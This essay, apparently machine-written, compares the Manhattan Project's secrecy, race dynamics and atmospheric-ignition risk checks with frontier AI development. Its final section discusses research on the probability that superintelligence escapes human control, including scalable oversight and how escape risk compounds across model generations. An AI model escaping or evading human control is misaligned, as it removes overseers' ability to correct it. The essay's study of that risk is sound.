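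Grace concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average across the ways events might have gone. They may have made little difference to what did happen, because Germany fell far behind for other reasons. Its leaders never gave the project more than moderate support, and until February 1945 its physicists used inefficient reactor layouts. But nobody in New York knew this in 1940, and withholding a few papers was a small sacrifice.

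Szilard's campaign also had an effect he did not plan. Wellerstein traces a gradual change from individual self-censorship to screening by journals, then to secrecy under civilian officials and, by 1943, under the military. The people who set up each stage expected it to be temporary.

### What the spies passed on

Military secrecy was much stricter than that of Breit's committee, but Soviet intelligence repeatedly got through it. Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet programme, noted in 1944 that the latest batch of documents he had reviewed came to about 3,000 pages. Ord lists the most important items, though he is unsure who supplied some of them.

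| Date | Source of the information | What the Soviet Union learned |
|---|---|---|
| September 1941 | John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister | A summary of the MAUD report |
| Early 1942 | Several people | The United States, Britain and Germany were all working on a bomb |
| March 1943 | Possibly Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British programme | Reactors could run on natural uranium and would make plutonium for bombs |
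| February 1945 | Possibly Donald Maclean, a British diplomat | The United States and Britain were buying up the world's uranium |
| September 1945 | David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos | Details of parts of the plutonium bomb |
| October 1945 | Fuchs, who had moved to Los Alamos | A very detailed account of the plutonium bomb |

Secrecy delayed the Americans as much as the Russians. The head of the American committee filed his copy of the British report away without showing it to American scientists, so they saw the findings at about the same time as Cairncross's summary reached Moscow, or perhaps slightly later.

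Money seldom motivated the spies. The Soviet Union was an ally against Hitler, and its recruiters did better by appealing to "the good of the world". Security clearances and fences offered little protection against people who had legitimate access and thought they were doing right.

Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet programme one to two years. The higher figure rests mainly on the plutonium route, which Soviet physicists learned about in March 1943 and would otherwise have read about in August 1945. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, so on this estimate it would have done so by 1950 or 1951 without spies. The information was valuable, but the programme also needed factories and ore. In 1943 it had about 20 scientists and a couple of tonnes of uranium. According to Kurchatov, uranium captured in Germany at the end of the war brought forward the first Soviet plutonium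 reactor by about a year, roughly the lower estimate for the time saved by all the spying.

### What Hiroshima gave away

The most valuable secret may have been that a bomb was possible at all. Before August 1945, governments were reluctant to commit to a bomb programme because it might need ten more years or ten times the money than expected, and they could lose everything they had spent. After Hiroshima, they all knew that such a programme could succeed, and the Soviet Union immediately expanded its own. No security system could have prevented this, since the United States could not use the bomb and also hide that it worked.

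Six days after Hiroshima, the American government published much more in the Smyth Report, an official account of the project that Groves had commissioned. It covered uranium separation, reactors and plutonium but left out the most sensitive details of bomb design. Groves knew that thousands of scientists would soon go home and talk. By releasing much of the information, he could make clear what was still secret and prosecute anyone who disclosed it. The Smyth Report gave a democratic reason for publication, which Krepon (2011) quotes: citizens "must be informed if they are to discharge their responsibilities wisely".

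The Soviet Union already knew much of what was in the report, but the report helped confirm what its spies had said. The first edition also included, by mistake, a sentence about a problem that can shut a reactor down. The censors removed it from the second edition, but Soviet readers compared the two line by line, noticed the missing sentence and realized that the problem was important.

Physicists soon showed how hard it would be to enforce the limits Groves had set. In early 1946 a group of them submitted a textbook on nuclear physics to a publisher and ran into legal trouble. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* recounts their protest that a physicist of any nationality could have worked out its contents from the Smyth Report and the recent literature. Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime science, had made a similar point to President Truman in September 1945. He wrote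 that the real secret lay in the construction of the bombs and the manufacturing processes, and that nobody could keep the underlying science from Russia without also keeping it from most American scientists.

### Szilard's case and Bohr's

In 1939 Szilard wanted secrecy because he feared that dictatorships, above all Hitler's, might use the results. He was willing to suspend the normal rules of science to delay those governments. He did not favor secrecy in general, and Weart notes that both he and Teller later argued strongly for open publication.

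Bohr objected to secrecy on principle, because he thought the world's progress depended on science being completely open and above national disputes. He still went along with Szilard's plan in 1939, so he evidently thought an emergency could justify an exception. By 1944 he was applying his belief in openness to the bomb as well, and wanted to tell the Soviet Union about it before anyone used it.

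The wartime record partly supports both Szilard and Bohr. Openness corrects mistakes, and the German error over graphite lasted because nobody outside pointed it out. That favours secrecy towards an enemy, but the British made the same error and would have lost time if the Americans had not shared their result. Bohr was also right that secrecy would cause suspicion. Soviet leaders learned from their spies how to build a bomb and that their allies were hiding one from them. Szilard had the stronger case in 1940, when the aim was to delay one enemy for a few years and Germany might have been ahead. Once Germany was out of the race and the Soviet Union already had the information, secrecy achieved much less.

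### Secrecy among AI companies

AI has also moved from openness towards secrecy, though mainly for commercial reasons. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, for anyone to use. In 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 without saying how large it was or how it had trained it. AI companies also have to guard against their own customers, which the Manhattan Project did not have. A rival can ask a model a huge number of questions and train another model on the answers, which transfers some of the first model's abilities without stealing its weights. Analytics Insight's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic unite to counter AI model replication* reports that companies are tightening access, monitoring use and limiting large-scale queries.

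Ord infers from the success of the Soviet spies that even an AI company with security as good as that of Los Alamos should expect its key ideas to reach rivals within about two months to two years. A company that plans to build powerful AI first and make it safe afterwards would therefore have very little time to make it safe, so safety work has to happen during development. The estimate rests on one country's success, and Ord concedes that the Soviet Union had unusual advantages, including sympathisers in the right places. However, AI companies are vulnerable in another way, because they compete for the same staff, and engineers who change jobs take with them know-how that no security system can hold back.

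A closer parallel to 1939 came in 2026, when AI models began to find flaws in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private. The early results were public. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publication did little harm.

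Later findings were more serious. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates. They said the public faced no immediate threat. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Google had made similar but more limited progress. The companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

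Accounts differ on what the government asked of them. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, relays a New York Times report that the National Security Agency (NSA), America's code-breaking agency, asked both companies to pause such research and leave further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. VandeHei also reports a request to pause, but says it is unclear whether every company complied, and describes a fear among intelligence officials that China could steal the work. The NSA has since disputed these reports, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

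Officials also had to decide how much to tell the public. On 2 December the NSA urged a faster move to new encryption, citing private disclosures from AI companies, while a separate government statement the same day denied any "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes confused experts and plunging cryptocurrency prices. Other laboratories learn from such a warning that a search for weaknesses is likely to succeed, much as Hiroshima gave away information on a far larger scale.

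But the owners of computer systems can defend themselves, as nobody could against an atomic bomb. Post-quantum cryptography, designed to withstand quantum computers, relies on different mathematics and does not share these weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to it by mid-2027. Secrecy about the methods therefore only needs to last until enough other organisations have done the same. Secrecy cannot protect messages that someone has already intercepted and stored.

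The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts such caution about disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of laboratories, and that cryptography owes its strength to decades of open attempts to break it. She has an interest, having co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the evidence supports much of her argument. Two companies found weaknesses separately, just as German physicists arrived at Turner's idea within two months. Rediscovery is not always so quick, as the German mistake over graphite shows, and a pause at the leading laboratories might delay an attacker who depends on stealing their work, but it would also delay the people who have to repair the systems. Goldwasser's case is strong because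 those people can use the findings to make repairs. In 1939 Szilard had no such repair to offer, and a published neutron count mainly helped whoever wanted to build a bomb.

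## Was the bomb inevitable, and why did its makers go on?

German physicists reached Turner's plutonium idea two months after he did, and some of the people who built the bomb thought nobody could have prevented it. The best-known version of this view is Oppenheimer's remark that people find the deep things in science "because it was possible to find them", which Today in Science History traces to the epigraph of Rhodes's book. The remark is about discoveries, and a bomb also takes factories and money. But Oppenheimer (1945) made a similar claim about the bomb itself in *Oppenheimer's Farewell Speech*. In a passage reproduced by the National Museum of Nuclear Science and History, he listed the reasons his colleagues had given for building it, including that atomic weapons had a better chance of leading to "a reasonable solution" in the United States than anywhere else. He believed these reasons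 and thought he had given them all himself at one time or another, but he said that ultimately the work was "an organic necessity" and a scientist could not stop it.

Chadwick came to the same view by measurement. He told Weiner (1969), in *James Chadwick*, that in the autumn of 1939 he advised a British official that uranium had little or no military use. An American measurement suggested that a bomb would need almost a ton of uranium-235, which nobody could hope to separate. The figure bothered him, and on the day after Christmas he wrote to the official that he would do his own experiments. By the spring of 1941 his laboratory in Liverpool had nearly all the data, and he realised that a bomb was "not only possible—it was inevitable" (quoted in Tallarita). He felt unable to discuss it with his most senior colleagues, Frisch and the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, because neither was a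 British citizen. He started taking sleeping pills, and 28 years later he thought he had taken them every night since.

### Someone eventually, or the United States in 1945?

Chadwick expected "some country" to act on these ideas before long. The evidence is much weaker for the far stronger claim that the world was bound to have a bomb by August 1945.

Once Hahn had published, several people took the next steps at about the same time. Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer each thought of the chain reaction within about a week of the news. According to Ord, Fermi and Szilard independently saw in July 1939 that a reactor would work better with its uranium and moderator in separate layers than mixed together. British physicists also worked out the plutonium route independently, in early 1941. The Soviet Union went on to build a bomb in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. These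 later bombs are weaker evidence of inevitability, because all four governments already knew that a bomb worked, and the Soviet Union had a detailed description of one.

Physicists had missed fission for four years, and they might easily have missed it for another two. The United States had a bomb six and a half years after fission was discovered, so a two-year delay would have pushed the bomb into 1947 even at the wartime pace. In peacetime a government would have found it harder to justify spending so much on a weapon that might not work. A first bomb in the mid-1950s would have come after Stalin's death, when the prospects for international control might have been better, though nobody can test that. In Patel's interview *Richard Rhodes*, Rhodes similarly thinks the bomb was "essentially inevitable, though perhaps not such an accelerated program".

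### Five wartime programmes

Germany, Britain, the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan all had nuclear programmes during the war, and only the United States finished a bomb. Ord calls this "something of a natural experiment" because all five started from the same published physics. The table follows his account.

| Country | Government commitment | Scientists | Mistakes and shortages | First bomb |
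|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Moderate from 1939 | Lost many Jewish scientists, who fled | Wrong result for graphite; inefficient reactor layouts until 1945 | None |
| Britain | Moderate from 1940 | Strong in theory, with help from refugees | Wrong result for graphite | 1952 |
| United States | Minor until 1942, then far larger than anyone else's | 6,000 to 10,000 | Two years on a kind of uranium bomb that could not work | 1945 |
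| Soviet Union | Low priority after the German invasion of 1941; moderate from 1943 | About 20 in 1943 | Wrongly thought that reactors needed enriched uranium; little uranium | 1949 |
| Japan | Moderate from 1941 | About 100 researchers | Little uranium | None |

The American physicists were not obviously quicker than those in other countries. The British had to tell them that their idea of a uranium bomb would only fizzle, a mistake Soviet physicists had avoided. The clearest difference was how much the US government was willing to spend once Groves took charge.

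German leaders considered a similar effort in 1942 and decided against it. Their advisers expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the armaments industry needed the workers and materials. Their estimate was sensible, since the Americans took almost three years with far greater resources.

Five cases cannot prove that commitment was decisive. The United States was also the richest of the five countries and had taken in many of the scientists Hitler drove out, and its scientists did not work under air raids. In Liverpool, bombing once blew in Chadwick's laboratory windows every night for about a week. Mistakes could also weaken commitment. Ord suggests that the poor reactor layouts slowed the German programme and may have contributed to its loss of priority. But four capable countries that knew about fission ended the war without a bomb, so being capable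 and knowing about fission did not ensure that a country would soon have one.

### The report that Briggs filed away

The American commitment depended partly on one man's impatience. President Roosevelt set up a uranium committee in October 1939 after receiving a letter from Szilard and Albert Einstein. Ord describes the committee as badly run and short of resources. The government spent only about $15 million on the work before late 1942.

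Britain sent the committee the MAUD report of July 1941 but got no response. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why. He found that the committee's head, Lyman Briggs, had filed the report without showing it to his scientists. Oliphant then told Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley about the British results, and the two pressed the case in Washington. The large budget and the appointments of Groves and Oppenheimer followed.

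Someone else might have got the report out of Briggs's files if Oliphant had stayed at home, but the project had little time to spare. It tested its first bomb on 16 July 1945, and Japan announced its surrender on 15 August. If the work had otherwise gone at the same pace, a two-month delay at any point in the previous four years would have pushed the first test past the date of the surrender, though Japan might have fought on for longer without the bomb.

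### Why they started, and why they stayed

Fear of Germany started the British and American programmes. In their 1940 memorandum, Frisch and Peierls wrote that a bomb would probably kill large numbers of civilians, which "may make it unsuitable as a weapon for use by this country". They recommended work on it anyway, because Germany might be building one and the only effective reply would be to threaten to use a similar weapon. They conceded that quite possibly nobody in Germany had yet had the idea. Asked in later life why he had not dropped the subject, Frisch answered, "We were at war, and the idea was reasonably obvious." In the United States, Seaborg recalled a terrifying period "when we thought we were losing the race with Adolf Hitler".

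The guess was reasonable in 1940 but wrong by mid-1942, when Germany decided against a large programme. The Allies did not find this out for more than two years. Rhodes told Patel that they could have learned it only from a spy or an informer, and had neither. Ord is more critical, and finds it surprising that Britain and America did so little spying on the programme they feared most, even while repeatedly sabotaging the Norwegian plant that supplied its heavy water. Better intelligence might not have stopped the American project, since Groves had other uses for a bomb in mind, but it would have removed many of the scientists' reason for joining.

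Rotblat was one of them. He had gone to Los Alamos with the British mission, and in March 1944 he heard Groves say over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat explains in *Rotblat Account* that he had thought he was there to prevent a Nazi victory. Late that year, when it became clear that Germany had given up on a bomb, he asked to leave. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944, more than four months before Germany surrendered. Rhodes, speaking to Patel, instead puts the departure in May 1945, after the surrender. Holdren's *Retrospective* describes Rotblat as the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

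The intelligence chief at Los Alamos responded with a dossier accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat easily showed that the agents had invented conversations. The chief admitted that the dossier was worthless but still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. The official reason was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland.

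This secrecy may have affected the people who stayed. Word and Silence's *Week of the Bomb Wednesday* (2019) quotes Robert Wilson, a Los Alamos physicist who could not understand afterwards why he had not left. He said that leaving "simply was not in the air" and that he did not know of anyone who had done it, although someone had left and been ordered not to explain why.

Rotblat later collected the reasons his colleagues gave for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Most, in his view, had no moral scruples about it and were content to let other people decide how to use their work. Germany's defeat removed the original reason for the bomb but none of these. Rotblat's account is one man's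 impressions, published forty years later, but Oppenheimer admitted to something like the curiosity it describes. He said that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead with it and argue about what to do only after it has succeeded.

### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

The scientists had little say in what became of their work. When Vannevar Bush took the MAUD findings to Roosevelt, the president gave a small political committee control of nuclear policy. Bush then told the scientists not to discuss or suggest policy. Ord thinks this was a large mistake, because the scientists had by then thought about the subject much harder than the politicians had.

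On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised the government on the bomb, concluded that the United States should use it on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science and History's *The Franck Report* (2017), scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory soon formed their own committee under the physicist James Franck. On 11 June Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, proposed first demonstrating the bomb to the world in a desert or on a barren island. They argued that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for any agreement to control such weapons.

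The Franck Report also addressed readers who thought an agreement on international control of nuclear weapons was hopeless, arguing that "if this race is inevitable, we have all reason to delay its beginning". A country that is ahead gains nothing by showing its rivals that the weapon works. The report estimated that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb four years later.

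The Interim Committee's scientific panel considered a demonstration and rejected it. Its members were Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago work. They saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use", according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science and History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016).

Szilard, who had served on Franck's committee, tried a petition to President Truman. The first version asked Truman to rule out atomic bombs in that phase of the war. It collected 59 signatures, but Szilard never submitted it (*Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*). He softened the demand to win more support. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) had 69 co-signers and opposed atomic attacks at least until the Allies had published detailed terms and Japan had had a chance to surrender. Teller meant to collect signatures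 at Los Alamos, but Oppenheimer talked him out of it, arguing that scientists had no business applying political pressure.

Truman never saw the petition. Ord writes that it went through James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who opposed it. According to the museum's more detailed account, Byrnes had refused to pass on an earlier memorandum by Szilard, and the petition went up the chain of command to Groves, who kept it until August. An assistant to the secretary of war then filed it as secret. Few of the signers worked on weapons again, because many could not get security clearance and others did not want the work.

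By June 1945 the objectors had very little leverage because most of the work was done. They would have had more in 1944, when the project could not easily have replaced its physicists. One physicist's departure made no visible difference. The departure of fifty together might have, but nobody tried to organise it.

### Familiar reasons at AI companies

Tallarita hears AI developers today give many of the reasons he found in Rhodes's history. Besides inevitability, the enemy and the inability to believe in disaster, he lists national prestige. Nuclear weapons became a mark of power, and Tallarita quotes an Australian diplomat, Richard Butler, who said other countries find it unfair that nuclear states claim to need such weapons while denying that anyone else does. Tallarita concludes that if superintelligence is technically possible, it is "extremely likely" that someone will build it. The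 nuclear record gives some support to this claim, provided it doesn't specify when. He also notes that the argument from inevitability makes his own question pointless, since nobody needs a reason to build what will exist anyway.

In the AI version of the enemy argument, China takes the place of Germany. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a forum post on Rhodes's later book about the hydrogen bomb, prefers to compare China with the Soviet Union, which was really racing. That comparison is closer in one respect, because Chinese companies publish capable open-weight models, whose existence can be confirmed without spying. It is harder to know what China would do if American companies slowed down, and people who fear China could be right about its abilities but wrong about its intentions. Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, asks whether the fears inside AI companies partly reflect misconceptions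 about China. The Allies' failure to check on Germany suggests that governments should make a serious effort to find out what China intends.

AI companies have their own case of simultaneous discovery. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a basic logic puzzle, must grow exponentially with the puzzle's size. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a refutation by its AI, which Lance Fortnow (2026) describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic also posted a refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). One of Anthropic's internal models had found the central method on 16 October. If either company had kept its result secret, the other would still have had a refutation.

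This resembles the week in 1939 when three physicists thought of the chain reaction. In both cases the result came quickly to anyone who had the right starting point, which was fission in 1939 and a sufficiently capable model in 2026. This is good evidence that a company cannot hold back what it discovers with its models for long if its rivals have models as good. Whether the companies had to build such models is a separate question, because a model, like a bomb, takes years of spending that somebody has to approve.

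Some of their employees have decided to stop. Thompson reports that in September 2026 the news that an Anthropic researcher had quit over safety rose to the top of the Wall Street Journal's website, and that dozens of politicians called for new rules. *AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) names the researcher as Jacob Coxon, who warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published a general appeal, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026).

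Coxon could say publicly what Rotblat had to keep to himself, so other employees at least know that they can leave. The usual objection to leaving is that the company will lose its internal critics and replace cautious people with less cautious ones. The Manhattan Project gives that objection little support, since Franck and Szilard stayed, argued their case well and changed nothing. But Rotblat's departure changed nothing either. Bengio's appeal depends on so many people leaving that a company cannot easily replace them, which did not happen at Los Alamos.

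A company can also promise to stop. Anthropic had made commitments to pause that did not depend on what its rivals did, but it dropped them in February 2026. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety in November called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", partly for this reason, according to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026). A company that pauses alone falls behind its rivals and loses investors' money, and it may not make anyone safer if those rivals carry on. But dropping such a promise gives rivals less reason to expect restraint.

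### How a belief in inevitability can make itself true

Suppose two AI companies would both prefer that neither built superintelligence, but each would rather build it than have the other build it alone. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for one of the companies.

| | The rival stops | The rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| The company stops | 3 | 0 |
| The company builds | 2 | 1 |

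Let p be the company's estimate of the chance that its rival will build. Stopping is then worth 3(1 − p) on average, and building is worth 2(1 − p) + p, or 2 − p. Stopping is better if p is below one half, and building is better if p is above it. Two companies with the same preferences will therefore both stop if they trust each other and both build if they do not. If they build, each will see the other building and conclude that its distrust was justified.

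The argument fails if a company would rather build even when its rival stops, perhaps because it expects enormous profits or does not believe in the danger. Such a company would build whatever it believed its rival would do. The insiders who signed the open letter calling for a slowdown may well have preferences like those in the table, though their companies may not.

O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, criticises technology "prophets" for promoting the idea that superintelligence is inevitable and that only they can keep people safe from it. Oppenheimer's colleagues had made a similar claim about the United States and the bomb. The two beliefs support each other, because someone who is sure the technology is coming can justify building it just by believing they are the best person to do so, which most people find easy to believe.

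The wartime race with Germany existed mostly in the minds of Allied scientists, since Germany dropped out without knowing how far the Americans would go. But the bomb that the Allies built out of fear of Germany led Stalin to expand his own programme immediately after Hiroshima, and so helped to start an arms race that lasted for more than forty years.

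## How did the bomb's makers judge a risk that could not be undone?

In the summer of 1942 the bomb's makers briefly had a reason to stop that would have applied equally to every country. About eight physicists, led by Oppenheimer, were meeting at Berkeley to discuss whether a fission explosion could set off fusion, the joining of light nuclei that powers the Sun. During the meetings, Edward Teller asked what such an explosion would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can turn into oxygen and carbon and release energy. If that energy made the surrounding air react as well, a single test could burn the whole atmosphere. The physicists could not safely test this, so they had to rely on calculation.

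Oppenheimer thought the possibility terrible enough to go and tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton later recalled thinking it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". While Oppenheimer was away, Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, worked through the problem. As he described in a 1991 interview that appears in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe found the reaction "incredibly unlikely" and soon convinced Teller and Oppenheimer. According to Ord, the danger had seemed real only because Teller had started from very pessimistic assumptions. Teller later asked the physicist Emil Konopinski to do a more thorough calculation at Los Alamos.

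If Teller had been right, the Allies would have had to warn Germany as well as abandon their own project, because a German test would have been just as deadly. The Germans had a similar worry about fission. Hitler's armaments minister, Albert Speer, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not say for certain that a chain reaction would stop, and that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" that the earth might become a glowing star under his rule.

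By the Trinity test in July 1945, the risk that the bomb would set fire to the atmosphere had become a joke at Los Alamos, and Fermi offered bets on whether it would happen. Bethe told Horgan that his own worry that morning was that a part he had helped design would fail. But James Conant, a senior administrator of wartime science, thought for a moment that the atmosphere really had caught fire, because the flash lasted longer than he had expected.

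### Why the air does not burn

A wood fire spreads when burning wood heats the wood next to it faster than that wood loses heat. Likewise, a nuclear fire can spread through air only if fusion releases energy faster than the hot gas loses it.

The best-known calculation is the Los Alamos report LA-602, by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It is dated 14 August 1946, more than a year after Trinity, although a forum post, *Forestalling atmospheric ignition*, dates it to six months before the test. Konopinski and Teller had apparently written an earlier report in 1943, so the risk was checked before the test, but the 1946 report does not show how thorough that check was.

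Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei react, so the three physicists deliberately overestimated the danger. In their most pessimistic case, they assumed that every collision in which two nuclei touched caused a reaction, that every reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts, and that all of this energy stayed where it was released. They then calculated how fast the heated air would lose energy. Its electrons absorb some of the heat and radiate it, and most of this radiation escapes because air is transparent to it.

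The report's "safety factor" is the energy lost divided by the energy gained. A fire can spread only if the factor falls below 1. The factor falls as the air gets hotter, reaching a minimum of about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees. This is close to 1, and the report calls it the only disquieting feature of the result. But in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Bethe (1946) put the temperature of the air around an atomic bomb at about a million degrees, 100,000 times lower.

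According to the report's summary, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, a bomb would have to be larger than 1,000 cubic metres to heat enough air to the dangerous temperature. Even then, the escaping radiation would take more energy from the hot electrons. This protection relies on Compton scattering, which Arthur Compton had discovered twenty years earlier.

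The report's conclusion was more guarded than its summary. It found it "unreasonable" to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread, but left open a remote chance that the air could burn in some less simple way. It also warned that a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might still cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. It called further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental support.

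Bethe had a second argument, which depended less on having a complete list of reactions. Stars contain all the elements that are abundant in air and water. If those elements reacted readily at temperatures up to 20 million degrees, then the accepted figure for the centre of an ordinary star, the stars would already have used them up. The most likely reaction at a bomb's temperature is between two hydrogen nuclei. Even at 20 million degrees, it would take billions of years to consume a star's hydrogen, which makes it at least 10¹⁷ times too slow for an explosion. Stars keep burning because their heat escapes very slowly, whereas a small pocket of hot water or air cools almost at once. Bethe admitted that the temperatures inside stars were partly theoretical, so he treated this argument as supporting evidence.

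Some scientists still had doubts. In March 1946 Percy Bridgman, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist who worked on high pressures, wrote to Bethe about plans to explode a bomb under water. He admitted that he was no nuclear physicist but warned that "even the best human intellect has not imagination enough" to foresee what might happen in new territory. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory, calculated that igniting the oceans would require twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the water contains, and a bomb that released as much energy as 20 trillion tons of TNT. They concluded that neither the air nor the real oceans could ignite under any circumstances.

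### Three in a million

The common claim that the scientists calculated the chance of destroying the world as just under three in a million comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in The American Weekly in 1959, after talking to Compton. She wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if calculation had proved the chance to be more than about three in a million, and that the result was "slightly less". According to Inside Science, Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, repeated the figure in 1975. Bethe replied that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible".

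There is little reason to think the three-in-a-million figure came from a calculation. Buck was reporting a conversation about events seventeen years earlier. LA-602 gives no probability, since its safety factor is a ratio of two amounts of energy. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and that Compton had never seen the calculations. Bethe had been less categorical soon after the war, when, according to Time, he told a Senate committee that ignition "seems extremely unlikely". Compton may well have named three in a million as the most he would accept, but nobody seems to have calculated a probability to compare with it.

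Later writers have also miscopied Buck's figure. Horgan and a 2025 Guardian report, *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, both give it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. An AI paper from the same year gives three in a hundred thousand, which is ten times larger.

Three in a million is easier to assess as a threshold. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all equals about 7,000 expected deaths, fewer than the war caused on a typical day. Compton's limit looks strict enough if only those people are counted, but anyone who also counts the people who would have been born later would want a far lower limit.

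### A secret check, and a bomb three times too strong

Ord gives the physicists credit for taking Teller's question seriously, but he criticises how they answered it. Wartime secrecy ruled out external review, so their answer received less outside scrutiny than an ordinary academic paper. The physicists also wanted the bomb for their country, which could have made them too ready to accept a reassuring answer. And Ord doubts that a handful of scientists, or even a whole nation, had the right to decide for everyone else that the check was good enough. He suggests that, without breaking secrecy, the project could have asked one team to make the best case against going ahead and another to analyse the problem from scratch.

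Such checks matter because a calculation may itself be wrong. Suppose that a sound calculation would put the risk at one in a billion, but that there is a 1 per cent chance of a serious mistake in it. Suppose also that, if there is a mistake, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The total risk is then

0.99 × 0.000000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001,

or about one in 100,000. Almost all of it comes from the possible mistake, and it is more than three times Compton's limit. These numbers are invented, but they show why a second team may reduce the risk more than another decimal place from the first.

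In 1954, American weapons scientists badly underestimated the energy of Castle Bravo, an early test of a fusion bomb. They expected it to release as much energy as five million tons of TNT, but it released about three times that, more than 1,000 times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. They had assumed that lithium-7, the heavier of the two forms of lithium in the fuel, would contribute nothing, but it contributed more energy than the other form. The explosion contaminated a much larger area than they had planned for and caused an international incident. Ord points out that they had spent longer on this calculation than on the ignition problem and knew more about fusion by then. He thinks people should demand less than a 1 per cent chance of a major error when everyone's survival depends on a calculation, and given the Bravo error, he is not confident that the ignition check met that standard.

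Bravo is good evidence that experts in this field could overlook an important reaction, but much weaker evidence that the ignition result was unsafe. The Bravo team wanted an accurate prediction, which any missing reaction would spoil. Konopinski and his colleagues only needed an upper limit, so they could use the worst plausible value where they lacked a measurement. An error as large as Bravo's would have wiped out the margin of 1.6, but that margin applied at a temperature no bomb came near. Bethe's argument from the stars would also have held if the physicists had missed a reaction, as long as that reaction could happen at stellar temperatures. We also can't estimate how often such calculations fail from one famous failure.

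Ord's complaint about the procedure is still valid, because the physicists did not know in advance that the answer would be reassuring. Outsiders could check Bethe's public explanation, but it appeared after three atomic explosions.

### A Compton constant for AI

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) call the probability that superintelligence will escape human control the "Compton constant". Their paper, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, is the one that gave Compton's figure as three in a hundred thousand, though they acknowledge that the story about him is apocryphal. One of them, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, wants AI companies to calculate the constant. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he said, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations*. He hopes that if several companies calculate it in the same way, the resulting figure will create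 political pressure for safety measures.

Other dangerous industries already have numerical limits on risk. Engels and colleagues cite American standards of less than one fatality per 100,000 hours for aircraft, and less than one case of core damage per 10,000 years for a nuclear reactor. They also show how repeated risks add up. If each new generation of AI had an independent 10 per cent chance of permanently escaping human control, the chance that people were still in control would fall below one half by the seventh generation. Repeating the Trinity test would not have added to the risk in this way, because the laws of physics would have been the same the second time. A much larger bomb did raise a new question, and Bethe wanted a new calculation before anyone tested one.

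Nobody knows how to calculate such a probability for superintelligence. Prominent experts give very different estimates, often for different events.

| Expert | Estimate | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning | Negligible | Loss of human control |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic | 10 to 20 per cent (2023) | Loss of human control |
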